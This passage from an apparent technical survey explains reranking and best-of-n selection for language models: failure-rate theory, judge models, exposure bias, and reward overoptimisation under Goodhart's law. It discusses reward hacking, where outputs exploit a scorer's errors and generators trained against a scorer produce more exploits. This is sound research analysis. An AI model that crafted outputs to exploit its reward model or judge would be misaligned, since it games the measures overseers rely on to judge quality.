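If each of N candidates is unacceptable with probability ε, the failure rate is ε^N only when the reranker is perfect and the candidates are independent. Farinhas and colleagues also worked out what happens without these two conditions.

To describe an imperfect reranker, they use the *Mallows model*, a standard probability distribution over rankings. Each swap of neighbouring candidates that separates a ranking from the true order multiplies its probability by a number q between 0 and 1. The chance that the reranker returns the candidate whose true rank is j is then proportional to q^(j−1). A perfect reranker has q = 0, and a random one has q = 1. For values in between, the failure rate is

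P(failure) = ([q(1 − ε) + ε]^N − q^N) / (1 − q^N)

This error probability approaches zero exponentially as the list grows, for every q below 1. In long lists, the reranker performs like a perfect reranker with a worse generator, whose error rate is q(1 − ε) + ε instead of ε. For ε = 0.3 and q = 0.5, that rate is 0.65.

Being better than random is not enough in general. Farinhas and colleagues give the example of a reranker whose chance of returning a candidate falls in a straight line from the top of the true order to the bottom. Its failure rate levels off at ε². In a long list, it does about as well as someone who draws two candidates at random and returns the better one, which fails when both are unacceptable. The formulas give these failure rates for ε = 0.3:

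| Failure rate (%) | 4 candidates | 10 candidates | 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.8 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| Mallows, q = 0.5 | 12.4 | 1.2 | under 0.01 |
| Mallows, q = 0.9 | 26.7 | 20.8 | 0.07 |
| Straight line | 17.4 | 12.8 | 9.4 |
| Random | 30 | 30 | 30 |

With 10 candidates, the straight-line reranker is well ahead of the weaker Mallows reranker, but with 100 it is far behind. The Mallows reranker returns the best candidate at least 10 per cent of the time, however long the list. The straight-line reranker spreads its choices over more candidates as the list grows, so the bad candidates' combined share of those choices stays fixed. A test on short lists therefore can't show which reranker will be better on long ones. Farinhas and colleagues also analyse the *Zipf-Mandelbrot* model, in which the chance of returning a low-ranked candidate falls more slowly than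 in the Mallows model. They prove that its failure rate still goes to zero, but they don't prove how fast.

Candidates for the same input are not independent, because some inputs are harder than others. To allow for this, Farinhas and colleagues give each input its own error rate τ, drawn from a Beta distribution. A perfect reranker fails only when all N candidates are wrong, so its failure rate is the average of τ^N. If all error rates are equally likely, this average is 1/(N + 1), or 9 per cent for ten candidates. Ten independent candidates with the same average error rate, 0.5, would all be wrong only 0.1 per cent of the time. For large N, the failure rate falls roughly as N^(−β), where β is one of the distribution's two parameters. The fitted values of β were 0.31 for computer programs and 0.46 for medical translation. At those values, halving a perfect reranker's failure rate when the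 list is already long takes about nine times as many candidates for programs and between four and five times as many for translation.

The fitted curves matched the failure rates on unseen test data reasonably well, for up to 200 programs and 50 translations per input. The translation test was not fully independent, because the automatic metric that determined which translations were acceptable also guided one of the two selection methods, the one with fewer failures.

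The theory depends on two assumptions that may not hold in practice. The first is that every input has some chance of an acceptable candidate. If the generator never solves 5 per cent of its inputs, no reranker can bring the failure rate below 5 per cent. The second, built into the Mallows model, is that the reranker is less likely to return the worst candidate than any other. A scorer that gives its highest score to a particular kind of bad output breaks this assumption, and longer lists are more likely to contain such an output. The theory therefore can't rule out overoptimisation, because it excludes the scoring errors that cause it.

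Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, distinguish *coverage* (whether the list contains a good candidate) from *identifiability* (whether the chooser has any evidence of which candidate is good). They prove that coverage can be almost perfect without improving identifiability at all. Suppose 99 of 100 possible answers are acceptable, and the chooser has no evidence of which one is bad. Drawing more samples would not help it avoid the bad answer.

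A judge that is only slightly better than chance can still choose reliably if it can cast many independent votes. Suppose it prefers the good candidate to a bad one with probability 1/2 + σ. Sunkaraneni and colleagues use a bound under which the chance that a majority of r independent votes is wrong falls at least as fast as exp(−2rσ²). For a judge that is right 60 per cent of the time, 231 votes bring the bound down to 1 per cent. A trained scorer normally can't provide independent votes, because it gives the same candidate the same score every time, so rerunning it adds nothing.

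### Results with current models

Recent systems often replace the trained scorer with a general language model prompted to judge the candidates. Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested such judges on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, solved 67.0 per cent of the tasks with one attempt. When the judges chose from eight attempts, the success rate rose to 76.4 per cent, compared with 79.0 per cent for an oracle. The judges recovered 78 per cent of the possible gain on this benchmark, and 85 and 77 per cent on two sets of mathematics problems.

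These shares are about twice the best that Lee and colleagues obtained. Better choosers probably explain only part of the difference, because an oracle that selects for correct repairs benefits less from lucky matches than one that selects for BLEU. For a fixed set of repairs by another model, Qwen3.6-27B, recovery rose from 24 to 40 per cent when the judge also received information about the surrounding code. Sunkaraneni and colleagues found cases where a misaligned judge made the result worse than no selection.

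The form of the judge's score also matters. A judge that gives whole-number scores often rates two attempts equally, as happened in 27 per cent of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) instead average the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gives it. Doing this with 20 score levels raised the judge's accuracy at ranking a correct attempt above a failed one from 73.1 to 77.5 per cent. Their full system solved 86.5 per cent of the tasks. A perfect judge choosing from every attempt on the public leaderboard would have solved 98.9 per cent, but those attempts came from many systems.

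In translation, large gains have persisted, but BLEU no longer registers them. Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, drew up to 1,024 translations per sentence from Qwen2.5 models and chose among them with a quality estimation model. The table gives their English–Chinese results on XCOMET, a neural metric, and on BLEU:

| Generator | XCOMET, 1 candidate | XCOMET, 8 | XCOMET, 1,024 | BLEU, 1 | BLEU, 1,024 |
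|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 70.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 |
| 14 billion | 76.4 | 79.1 | 80.1 | 37.5 | 37.7 |
| 72 billion | 77.3 | 79.5 | 80.9 | 40.6 | 40.6 |

Scores on two other neural metrics also rose, as did human ratings for English–Japanese. Tan and colleagues suggest that BLEU misses improvements in meaning when the wording differs from the reference. Lee and colleagues' scorer had learned to predict BLEU, which makes its large BLEU gains less surprising.

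As in 2021, reranking helped stronger generators less. The smallest model improved by 6.8 points on XCOMET and the largest by 3.6. More than half of each gain came from the first eight candidates. With eight candidates, the 14-billion-parameter model scored higher than a single translation from the 72-billion-parameter model and needed about a quarter of the memory. When memory was not a constraint, using a larger model generally gave better quality than drawing many samples from a smaller one with the same computation.

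Selection can also add more when a generator's answers vary more. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) tested models on questions about laboratory procedures. Claude Opus 5's single answers earned 59.2 per cent of the available marks, and an oracle choosing the best of ten answers recovered 39.5 per cent of the missing marks. The oracle recovered only 20 to 23 per cent for three GPT-5.6 models, whose answers varied less. One of these, GPT-5.6 Sol, was level with Kimi K3 on single answers but clearly behind it on the best of ten. Someone who compares generators only on single answers can therefore pick the wrong one to use with a reranker.

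Scorers also need testing on full lists. On *RMGAP* (2026), which tests how well reward models handle varied preferences, one of the leading models judged 70 per cent of pairs correctly, but reward models generally found it much harder to pick the best of several responses. A scorer with 70 per cent accuracy on pairs would rank the best response above three rivals only 34 per cent of the time if its mistakes were independent. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) found that a language-model judge with 8 billion parameters, used as a reranker, improved on greedy search much less than one with 70 billion. A well-designed benchmark can still predict which reward models will rerank well. Across the reward models in *RewardBench 2* (2025), benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with average best-of-n results on other tasks, although the correlation was weaker for following precise instructions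 and for recalling facts about obscure subjects.

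## Does a reranker escape the mismatch between training and use?

A reranker may improve on its generator partly because it has learned from generated text, which may protect it from exposure bias. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, gave exposure bias its name and warned that a generator's errors would quickly accumulate, because each wrong word becomes part of the input for the next. The argument for reranking, which Lee and colleagues put briefly, has five steps:

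1. A generator learns from correct prefixes (a prefix is the text so far).
2. In use, it continues prefixes that it wrote itself.
3. Its errors therefore compound as the text gets longer.
4. A scorer learns from complete generated outputs, the same kind of text it will judge.
5. The scorer therefore avoids the mismatch and can detect the damage.

The first two points describe how language models are ordinarily trained and run. The other three are testable claims, and the experimental results are mixed.

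### Do a generator's errors compound?

Suppose a generator picks a wrong token 0.1 per cent of the time after a correct prefix, and writes texts of 100 tokens. If an error has no effect on later tokens, the average text contains 0.1 errors. If the first error makes every later token wrong, the average is about 5, because about one text in ten contains an error and about half the tokens in such a text are wrong. The average number of errors grows in proportion to the length in the first case and to its square in the second.

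He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, tested which case is closer to the truth. They gave a language model trained on Wikipedia the first 20 words of an article, followed by a prefix of 20 to 60 words that was either the article's real text or the model's own continuation. The model then wrote 20 more words. If exposure bias were serious, the model should have written much better after real text, and the difference should have grown with the length of the prefix. Automatic scores for quality and diversity were at most about 1 per cent higher after real text, and the difference did not grow consistently. Human raters, scoring from 0 to 5, gave an average of 3.74 after 20 words of real text and 3.72 after 20 words of the model's own. After 60 words, the averages were 3.61 and 3.59.

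The model also partly recovered from bad prefixes. When He and colleagues shuffled the words of the real prefixes, the model's next words scored clearly worse, but the gap shrank as it wrote more. They suggest that exposure bias may be small because a model mostly writes the kinds of text it saw most in training, which are also the kinds it predicts best. The effect would be large only if a model mostly wrote the kind of text it predicts worst.

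Their test has limits, which they acknowledge. A model that ignored its prefix entirely would pass, however bad its writing. The texts were also short. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, studied texts of up to 512 tokens and reached the opposite conclusion. They had a small GPT-2 model continue Wikipedia passages and compared its next-token probabilities with those of a reference model, a GPT-2 model with further training on Wikipedia. Errors grew almost with the square of the length. The excess over what the model would have produced without any accumulation depended on how it chose its tokens:

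| Method | Excess error |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 70% |
| Greedy search | 61% |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 39% |
| Sampling, temperature 1.2 | 25% |

He and colleagues used sampling, which may explain part of the disagreement. The reference model may explain more of it, because it had also learned from human-written text and its probabilities may be unreliable on the odd, repetitive passages where errors seem to accumulate.

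Researchers also disagree about what counts as exposure bias. In *Rethinking Exposure Bias in Adversarial Language Modeling*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) gave models longer and longer prefixes to complete. Quality fell faster when the prefixes came from new text than when they came from the training data, which they took as evidence of exposure bias. He and colleagues object that this comparison measures how well a model continues new human text, not how well it continues its own.

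According to theoretical work, the answer depends on the generator's capacity. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) proves that, if some setting of the model's parameters matches the true distribution of texts, ordinary training need not do worse on longer texts. It concludes that the compounding of errors is not a fundamental limit of next-token prediction. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies models that can't match the true distribution exactly. For texts of H tokens, training can then produce a model about H times as far from the true distribution as the best one available, by a standard measure of distance between distributions. In the worst case, every training objective that adds up losses token by token has this problem. Compounding should therefore be a greater risk for a small generator with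 a complicated task.

### What do scorers detect?

Even if errors do compound, a scorer may succeed for other reasons. In *ColdGANs*, Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020) trained one discriminator on text that a generator had written freely. They trained a second on text for which the generator predicted each token from the correct preceding tokens, never from its own output. The two discriminators were equally accurate at the first token. The one trained on freely written text then improved more as the text got longer, as it should if errors accumulate. But the other was also fairly accurate, although exposure bias could not have affected the text it judged, so a generator's text also has detectable faults with other causes.

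The translation results of Lee and colleagues also suggest that learning from generated text is not the main advantage. Their trained reranker did little better than noisy-channel reranking, in which only the weights for combining the scores depend on generated translations. Noisy-channel reranking benefits from an additional model, but if training on the generator's outputs helped a lot, the gap should still have been wider.

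Ranzato and colleagues pointed out that generators learn to predict one word at a time, whereas people judge the finished text. A scorer trained on the quality of whole outputs can also correct this fault, even if exposure bias does no harm.

### Generators trained on their own samples

Ranzato and colleagues proposed changing the generator instead of adding a scorer. Their method began with ordinary training, then gradually let the generator write more of each text and rewarded it for scoring well on BLEU or a similar metric. With greedy search, it did much better than ordinary generators on summarisation, translation and image captioning. But the method changed both the prefixes and the training objective, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from removing exposure bias.

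Many current language models go through a stage of reinforcement learning that works on the same principle. During this stage a model learns from its own prefixes, so the initial premise of the argument for reranking no longer holds for these models.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering can be much less sensitive to their own errors. On each turn of the test, a model looked up the number assigned to a word and added it to a running total. The researchers rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Models that answered directly became less accurate as that share rose, even those with more than 200 billion parameters. Qwen3 models trained to reason first were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

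Reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for a correct answer instead of a plausible continuation. But the history also left out their earlier reasoning, so they may have treated each turn as a new problem. Removing the history helped the other models too. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from training on their own samples.

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods on mathematics and instruction following. Methods that used fresh samples from the generator strongly outperformed those that used a fixed set of responses. Refreshing the samples only at intervals worked about as well as refreshing them constantly, so a slight mismatch seems to do little harm.

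Exposure bias would explain this advantage, but Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) found more support for another explanation in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. A reward model can't contain more information than the comparisons it learned from, and sampling from the generator adds none, so they ask why reinforcement learning helps. They conclude that it helps mainly on tasks where judging an answer is simpler than writing one. On those tasks, the reward model can learn a fairly simple rule, and training then only has to search among generators that do well by that rule.

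If judging is easier than writing, a scorer can pick out good answers that the generator produces only occasionally. For generators trained on their own samples, this is a better argument for reranking than exposure bias is. Reranking will probably help less if the same reward model was already used to train the generator, because the generator has then learned much of what the scorer could add.

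The older mismatch still affects small models that learn by copying a larger model's written solutions. In *Backtracking When It Strays*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared such a model's next-token predictions after its own reasoning with its predictions after the larger model's reasoning. The difference grew as the reasoning got longer.

### Reranking can't repair the candidates

A reranker chooses among texts that the generator has already written, so any compounding of errors has already happened. Suppose each token has a 1 per cent chance of an error that spoils the whole output. A 100-token output is then free of errors 37 per cent of the time, and a list of 16 independent candidates almost always contains a good one. A 1,000-token output is free of errors only 0.004 per cent of the time, and 16 candidates include a good one in about 0.07 per cent of cases. Even a perfect scorer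 would almost always fail. (Real generators can correct some of their mistakes, which makes long outputs less hopeless than this.)

Sinha and colleagues saw something similar with majority voting, which returns the most common answer among several attempts. Voting only slightly increased the number of steps a model could carry out correctly, whereas reasoning at length within a single attempt increased it greatly. Like reranking, voting depends on the generator to produce a correct answer, although it uses no trained scorer.

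*To Beam Or Not To Beam* (2021) describes the same problem with discriminators, which sometimes judge every candidate to be machine-written, leaving no good one to choose. The paper replaces reranking with a search that compares many possible continuations before committing to the next token. This uses the scorer earlier, but on unfinished text, which discriminators judge less accurately.

### The scorer has a mismatch of its own

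Training on generated text prepares a scorer for the outputs of a particular generator used in a particular way. Scialom and colleagues trained discriminators on summaries that one generator had written at different temperatures. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, at 1 it samples from its own probabilities, and at an infinite temperature it picks tokens completely at random. The table gives the average probability that each discriminator assigned to a text being human:

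| Discriminator trained on | Human text | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Random tokens | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

The discriminator trained at temperature 0 rated random tokens as more human than human writing. The one trained at temperature 1 could hardly tell the generator's most probable summaries from human ones. Beam search also favours highly probable text, so a discriminator trained on ordinary samples could misjudge its candidates when reranking them. Training on all three kinds fixed most of these failures but made the discriminator less sure that human text was human.

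Small changes to the generator had a smaller effect. The probability that the discriminator trained at temperature 1 gave to samples rose from 0.23 to 0.31 when they came from a generator checkpoint saved one epoch earlier.

A similar problem affects process reward models, which score each step of a solution. To label a step automatically, developers often have a strong generator complete the solution many times from that point and record how often it reaches the right answer. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) points out that the scorer learns the strong generator's chances of success. If the strong generator succeeds from some point 90 per cent of the time and a weaker one 40 per cent, the scorer will greatly overestimate the weaker one's chances. Labels for finished answers don't have this problem, because whether an answer is correct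 doesn't depend on which generator wrote it.

A scorer can be given unfamiliar text even when the generator and its settings stay the same. It learns from typical candidates, but selection returns the one with the highest score, which is unusual by definition, and more so in a longer list. Yet the reranker that Lee and colleagues trained on lists of 5 seemed to lose little when it chose among 200 candidates, gaining 3.2 BLEU against 3.4 for the one trained on lists of 50. Using the same list length in training and use didn't help. On lists of 20, the reranker trained on lists of 50 gained 2.3 BLEU and the one trained on lists of 20 gained 2.2. The number of training examples seems to have mattered more than matching the list length.

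The mismatch may have been so mild because the faults most likely to affect the scorer's choices are common enough for it to learn about them. For example, a fault that appears in 1 of every 200 candidates will turn up in most lists of 200. With only 5 candidates for each of the 326,000 sentence pairs in the original training data, a scorer would still train on about 8,000 examples of that fault. This holds only for scorers that train on many outputs from the generator they will rank, and for faults that resemble one another. If a list contains many different rare faults, the scorer may have trained on none of them.

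Retraining the generator against a scorer creates a larger mismatch than reranking does, because the generator's outputs move away from the ones the scorer learned from. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) reports that larger reward models, more data and repeated retraining of the reward model reduce the resulting errors but don't eliminate them. With reranking, the original generator still writes every candidate, and the scorer can be trained on outputs from that same generator.

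## Why does harder selection favour the scorer's mistakes?

The top-scoring candidate in a list usually wins partly because it is good and partly because the scorer overrates it. A longer list has a higher winning score, and a higher winning score usually includes more overrating. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. Even with more overrating, the true quality of the chosen candidates may keep rising, level off or fall as the list grows, depending on the kind of mistakes the scorer makes.

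### Noise unrelated to quality

In the simplest model, a candidate's proxy score S is its true quality X plus a random error Z. Suppose that X and Z are independent and normally distributed (they follow the bell curve), and that both average zero. The expected true quality of a candidate with score s is then

E[X | S = s] = s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this formula to describe how selection is split between quality and noise. The fraction is the slope of the line that best predicts true quality X from proxy score S, which is their covariance divided by the variance of S. The covariance equals Var(X) because the noise is unrelated to quality. The formula also holds for the winner, because once its own score is known, the other candidates' scores add no information about its quality. The expected gain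 in true quality is therefore the gain in proxy score times this fraction.

If both variances are 1, the fraction is one half:

| Candidates | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true quality | Oracle's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 50 | 3.18 | 1.59 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The gain in proxy score is twice the gain in true quality at every list length, but true quality never falls. The reranker also achieves 71 per cent of the oracle's gain at every length, which matches the correlation of 0.71 between the proxy score and true quality.

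Each tenfold increase in candidates adds less true quality than the one before. Going from 10 to 100 adds about 0.7, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds about 0.5. The highest of n standard normal values averages at most √(2 log n), and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses this classical result to bound what any selection method can achieve. A noisier scorer therefore needs far more candidates to reach the same true quality. With a noise variance of 9 instead of 1, best-of-1,000 would reach a true quality of only 1.03, slightly less than a scorer with noise variance 1 reaches with 10 candidates.

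### One exploit in a thousand

A rare but severe mistake has a very different effect. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is an exploit, with a true quality of −3 and a proxy score that no ordinary candidate can beat. All other candidates follow the model above, with both variances equal to 1.

A list of n candidates contains no exploit with probability 0.999^n. The reranker then chooses as before, with an expected true quality of g(n), the figure in the third column above. Otherwise it returns an exploit. Overall, the expected true quality is

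0.999^n × g(n) − 3 × (1 − 0.999^n)

For n = 100, this is 0.905 × 1.77 − 3 × 0.095, or 1.32.

| Candidates | Chance of no exploit | True quality without an exploit | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| 50 | 95.1% | 1.59 | 1.37 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| 200 | 81.9% | 1.94 | 1.05 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 2.29 | −1.05 |

True quality peaks at about 60 candidates. At 200 it has fallen back to its level at 10, and at 1,000 the reranker does much worse than a random choice, which would average about zero. The proxy score keeps rising throughout. If exploits were ten times rarer, true quality would peak at a little over 400 candidates.

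An ordinary test of the scorer would hardly reveal the problem. The scorer would rank 75 per cent of random pairs correctly if there were no exploits, and exploits would lower that by only about 0.15 percentage points, because one pair in 500 contains an exploit.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where*, give a general account of this. They rank all of a generator's possible outputs by proxy score and let Q(u) be the average true quality at rank u, where u runs from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The expected true quality under best-of-n is

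V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du

As the number of candidates n grows, the weight n uⁿ⁻¹ shifts towards the highest-scoring outputs. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1 per cent of the generator's outputs, as ranked by the scorer, nearly half the time. A flaw confined to the top 0.1 per cent therefore has little effect until there are close to 1,000 candidates. Gui and colleagues also prove that true quality can fall as n grows only if Q decreases somewhere.

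Khalaf and colleagues go too far when they state that, under best-of-n, true quality has at most one turning point whatever the true reward. Suppose the outputs in the bottom half by proxy score are bad and those in the top half are good, except for a bad band between the top 1 per cent and the top 0.01 per cent. The chance of returning a good output rises from 49 per cent with one candidate to 92 per cent with 5, falls to 10 per cent with 1,000 and rises again to 63 per cent with 10,000. Gui and colleagues prove the weaker result that V can't have more turning points than Q, which allows for this case. If true quality has more than one peak, stopping when it first falls may miss the best list length.

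### Heavy-tailed errors

Harder selection can also lower true quality when the scorer's errors are unrelated to quality, if extreme errors are common enough. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding a value x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Financial returns are an example.

Suppose half of all candidates have a true quality of 0 and half have a true quality of 1. To reach the same proxy score, a candidate of quality 0 needs one more point of error. With normal noise, each additional point of error is less likely than the one before, so a very high score is strong evidence of quality. With Laplace noise, whose tails fall exponentially, an additional point always reduces the probability by the same factor. With heavy-tailed noise, such as Student's t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, an additional point makes almost no difference when the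 error is already large. The table shows the chance that a candidate with a given proxy score is one of the good ones, for noise of scale 1:

| Noise | Score of 2 | Score of 5 | Score of 10 | Score of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 82% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Laplace | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student's t | 75% | 68% | 60% | 51% |

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general result for systems that accept any output scoring above a threshold. If the scorer's error is independent of quality and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, the average true quality of accepted outputs returns to the generator's own average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, average true quality grows without bound. Gui and colleagues prove similar results for best-of-n when quality is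 bounded. As n grows, true quality approaches its maximum with normal errors, levels off below the maximum with Laplace errors, and returns to the generator's average with heavy-tailed errors.

True quality can rise over a long range of list lengths before it falls, so a rising curve doesn't show what will happen on longer lists. Gui and colleagues simulated lists of up to 512 candidates with several versions of Student's t-distribution, whose tails get lighter as the degrees of freedom increase. With 6 or fewer degrees of freedom, true quality rose and then fell at every noise level they tried. With 30, it was still rising at 512 candidates, although the theory predicts that it will eventually fall.

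Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used the larger model to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked light-tailed overall, and roughly normal on the Llama texts. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but samples of this size can easily miss a fault that occurs once in 100,000 texts.

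### Errors that depend on quality

If the scorer's error is independent of quality, best-of-n can't do worse on average than a random choice, because for any given error, a better candidate has a higher score and so a better chance of winning. Heavy-tailed independent errors can still remove all the benefit of selection. The average result can fall below the generator's average only if the errors are related to quality, as in the invented example, where the exploits cause huge errors only on bad outputs.

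Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the relationship between the scorer's error and true quality is much less obvious. True quality is normal with a variance of 1. The scorer is exactly right about every candidate whose quality is below −1 or above 1, and adds normal noise with a variance of 4 to the rest. The error has light tails and averages zero at every level of quality. Very high scores still nearly always belong to mediocre candidates, because only their scores contain noise. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the accepted candidates returns to zero.

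Gui and colleagues show that normally distributed noise can also make the selected output worse on average than a random one, if the noise is largest for the worst outputs. As the list of candidates grows, the expected quality of the winner approaches the quality level where the noise is greatest, even if that is the lowest level. In one of their simulations where true quality fell, the scorer still ranked candidates with 82.8 per cent accuracy.

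For tasks with right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose that the scores of correct answers are normal with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers are normal with μ_w and σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average, a second candidate improves the result. On long lists, however, the group with the larger spread supplies the top score. If wrong answers have the lower mean but the larger spread, the success rate first rises and then falls towards zero. The highest scores of the two groups are about level when

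n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

n* is very sensitive to the spreads. If the means differ by 1 and σ_c is 1, then n* is about 7 for σ_w = 1.5 and about 3,000 for σ_w = 1.25. The formula is only a rough guide to the best list length, since it ignores how common correct answers are. But it does show why accuracy on pairs poorly predicts performance on long lists. Pair accuracy determines whether adding a second candidate helps, but the effect of adding many more depends on the tails of the score distributions.

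The theory also narrows the explanations for the falls measured with real reward models. Independent normal noise can't produce a fall, as Gao and colleagues point out. Kwa and colleagues think the likely cause is a relationship between error and quality, because the reward models they tested looked light-tailed. They can't rule out heavy tails in the models Gao and colleagues used, which OpenAI had not released.

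### The four kinds of Goodhart effect

Overoptimisation is a case of *Goodhart's law*, popularly stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers rely on them for control. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak version of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong version, in which it does harm. They prove that the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which version applies.

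*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides Goodhart's law into four effects according to their causes. Only two of them can arise just from choosing among a fixed generator's outputs.

*Regressional* Goodhart means selecting noise along with quality, as in the signal-plus-noise model. It occurs whenever the proxy is imperfect. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and suggests that regressional Goodhart is the easiest Goodhart effect to correct, using Bayes' rule. In the model with unit variances, halving the winner's score gives an unbiased estimate of its quality. But halving every score leaves the order unchanged, so the same candidate still wins.

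*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when very high scores come from a region where the usual relationship between proxy and quality no longer holds. The scorer may have learned a rule that is only approximately right, or the relationship itself may change. Gao and colleagues describe a reward model whose training data contain only cases where longer answers are better. It learns to score longer answers higher without limit, although beyond some point extra length adds nothing. Sampling can find such outputs if the generator sometimes writes them, as with the rare exploit. Gao and colleagues expected this effect to be the main cause of the falls they measured.

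*Causal* Goodhart requires someone to intervene, for example by padding every answer because long answers have tended to be good. Reranking doesn't produce this effect because it only chooses among finished answers. Gao and colleagues use the term more loosely, to include selecting for length when length and quality merely share a cause, such as how informative the answer is. Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, that is a regressional or extremal effect, because no one has altered the answers.

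*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent with different goals, who exploits the choice of measure. A generator that has never been trained against the scorer has had no chance to adapt to it. But a generator that is now fixed may have been trained earlier against the same scorer or a similar one, so its samples may contain far more exploits. Gao and colleagues assumed that their models were not capable enough for adversarial strategies, but those were GPT-3 models from 2022, and they warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones.

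### How far does best-of-n move the outputs?

Comparing best-of-n with other methods requires a common unit, usually KL divergence. The standard formula for best-of-n is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Selection multiplies the probability of an output at rank u by n uⁿ⁻¹. The average logarithm of this factor over the chosen outputs is log n + (n − 1) × E[log u]. For the highest of n random ranks, the average of log u is −1/n, which gives the formula log n − (n − 1)/n. The result is 0.64 nats for 4 candidates, 1.84 for 16, 5.91 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000, the longest list that Gao and colleagues used.

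The formula doesn't depend on the scorer. A scorer that gave every possible text a fixed but arbitrary number would produce the same divergence as an excellent one, so a large divergence doesn't mean the selection improved the outputs.

The formula is exact only if ranks are continuous and no two candidates are ever the same. A language model has a limited set of possible outputs and can write the same one twice. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that for such a model the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula exceeds the true divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For long texts, δ is usually tiny. If it is one in a trillion, the difference for 1,000 candidates is at most 0.000002 nats.

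For short answers, the formula can greatly overstate the divergence. Beirami and colleagues consider a generator that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and a scorer that prefers 1. Even if the reranker always returns 1, it only doubles that output's probability, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats for 16 candidates and keeps growing as more are added.

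Best-of-n can multiply the probability of any output by at most n, which limits how quickly it can concentrate on an exploit. Retraining the generator has no such limit. Suppose one output in a million has a proxy score of 100,000 because of an error. Retraining could raise its probability to one in 1,000 with a divergence of only about 0.006 nats from the original generator. The average proxy score would rise by about 100 with no improvement in the other outputs. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with heavy-tailed proxy scores, a generator can achieve an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small divergence in this way. Best-of-n would need about 1,000 candidates, and a divergence of 5.9 nats, to return the same output one time in 1,000. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) likewise finds that best-of-n avoids the severe form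 of this failure. For a class of moderately heavy tails, the proxy reward it can reach grows only as a power of log n. This bound doesn't guarantee good outputs, since true quality can still return to the generator's average.

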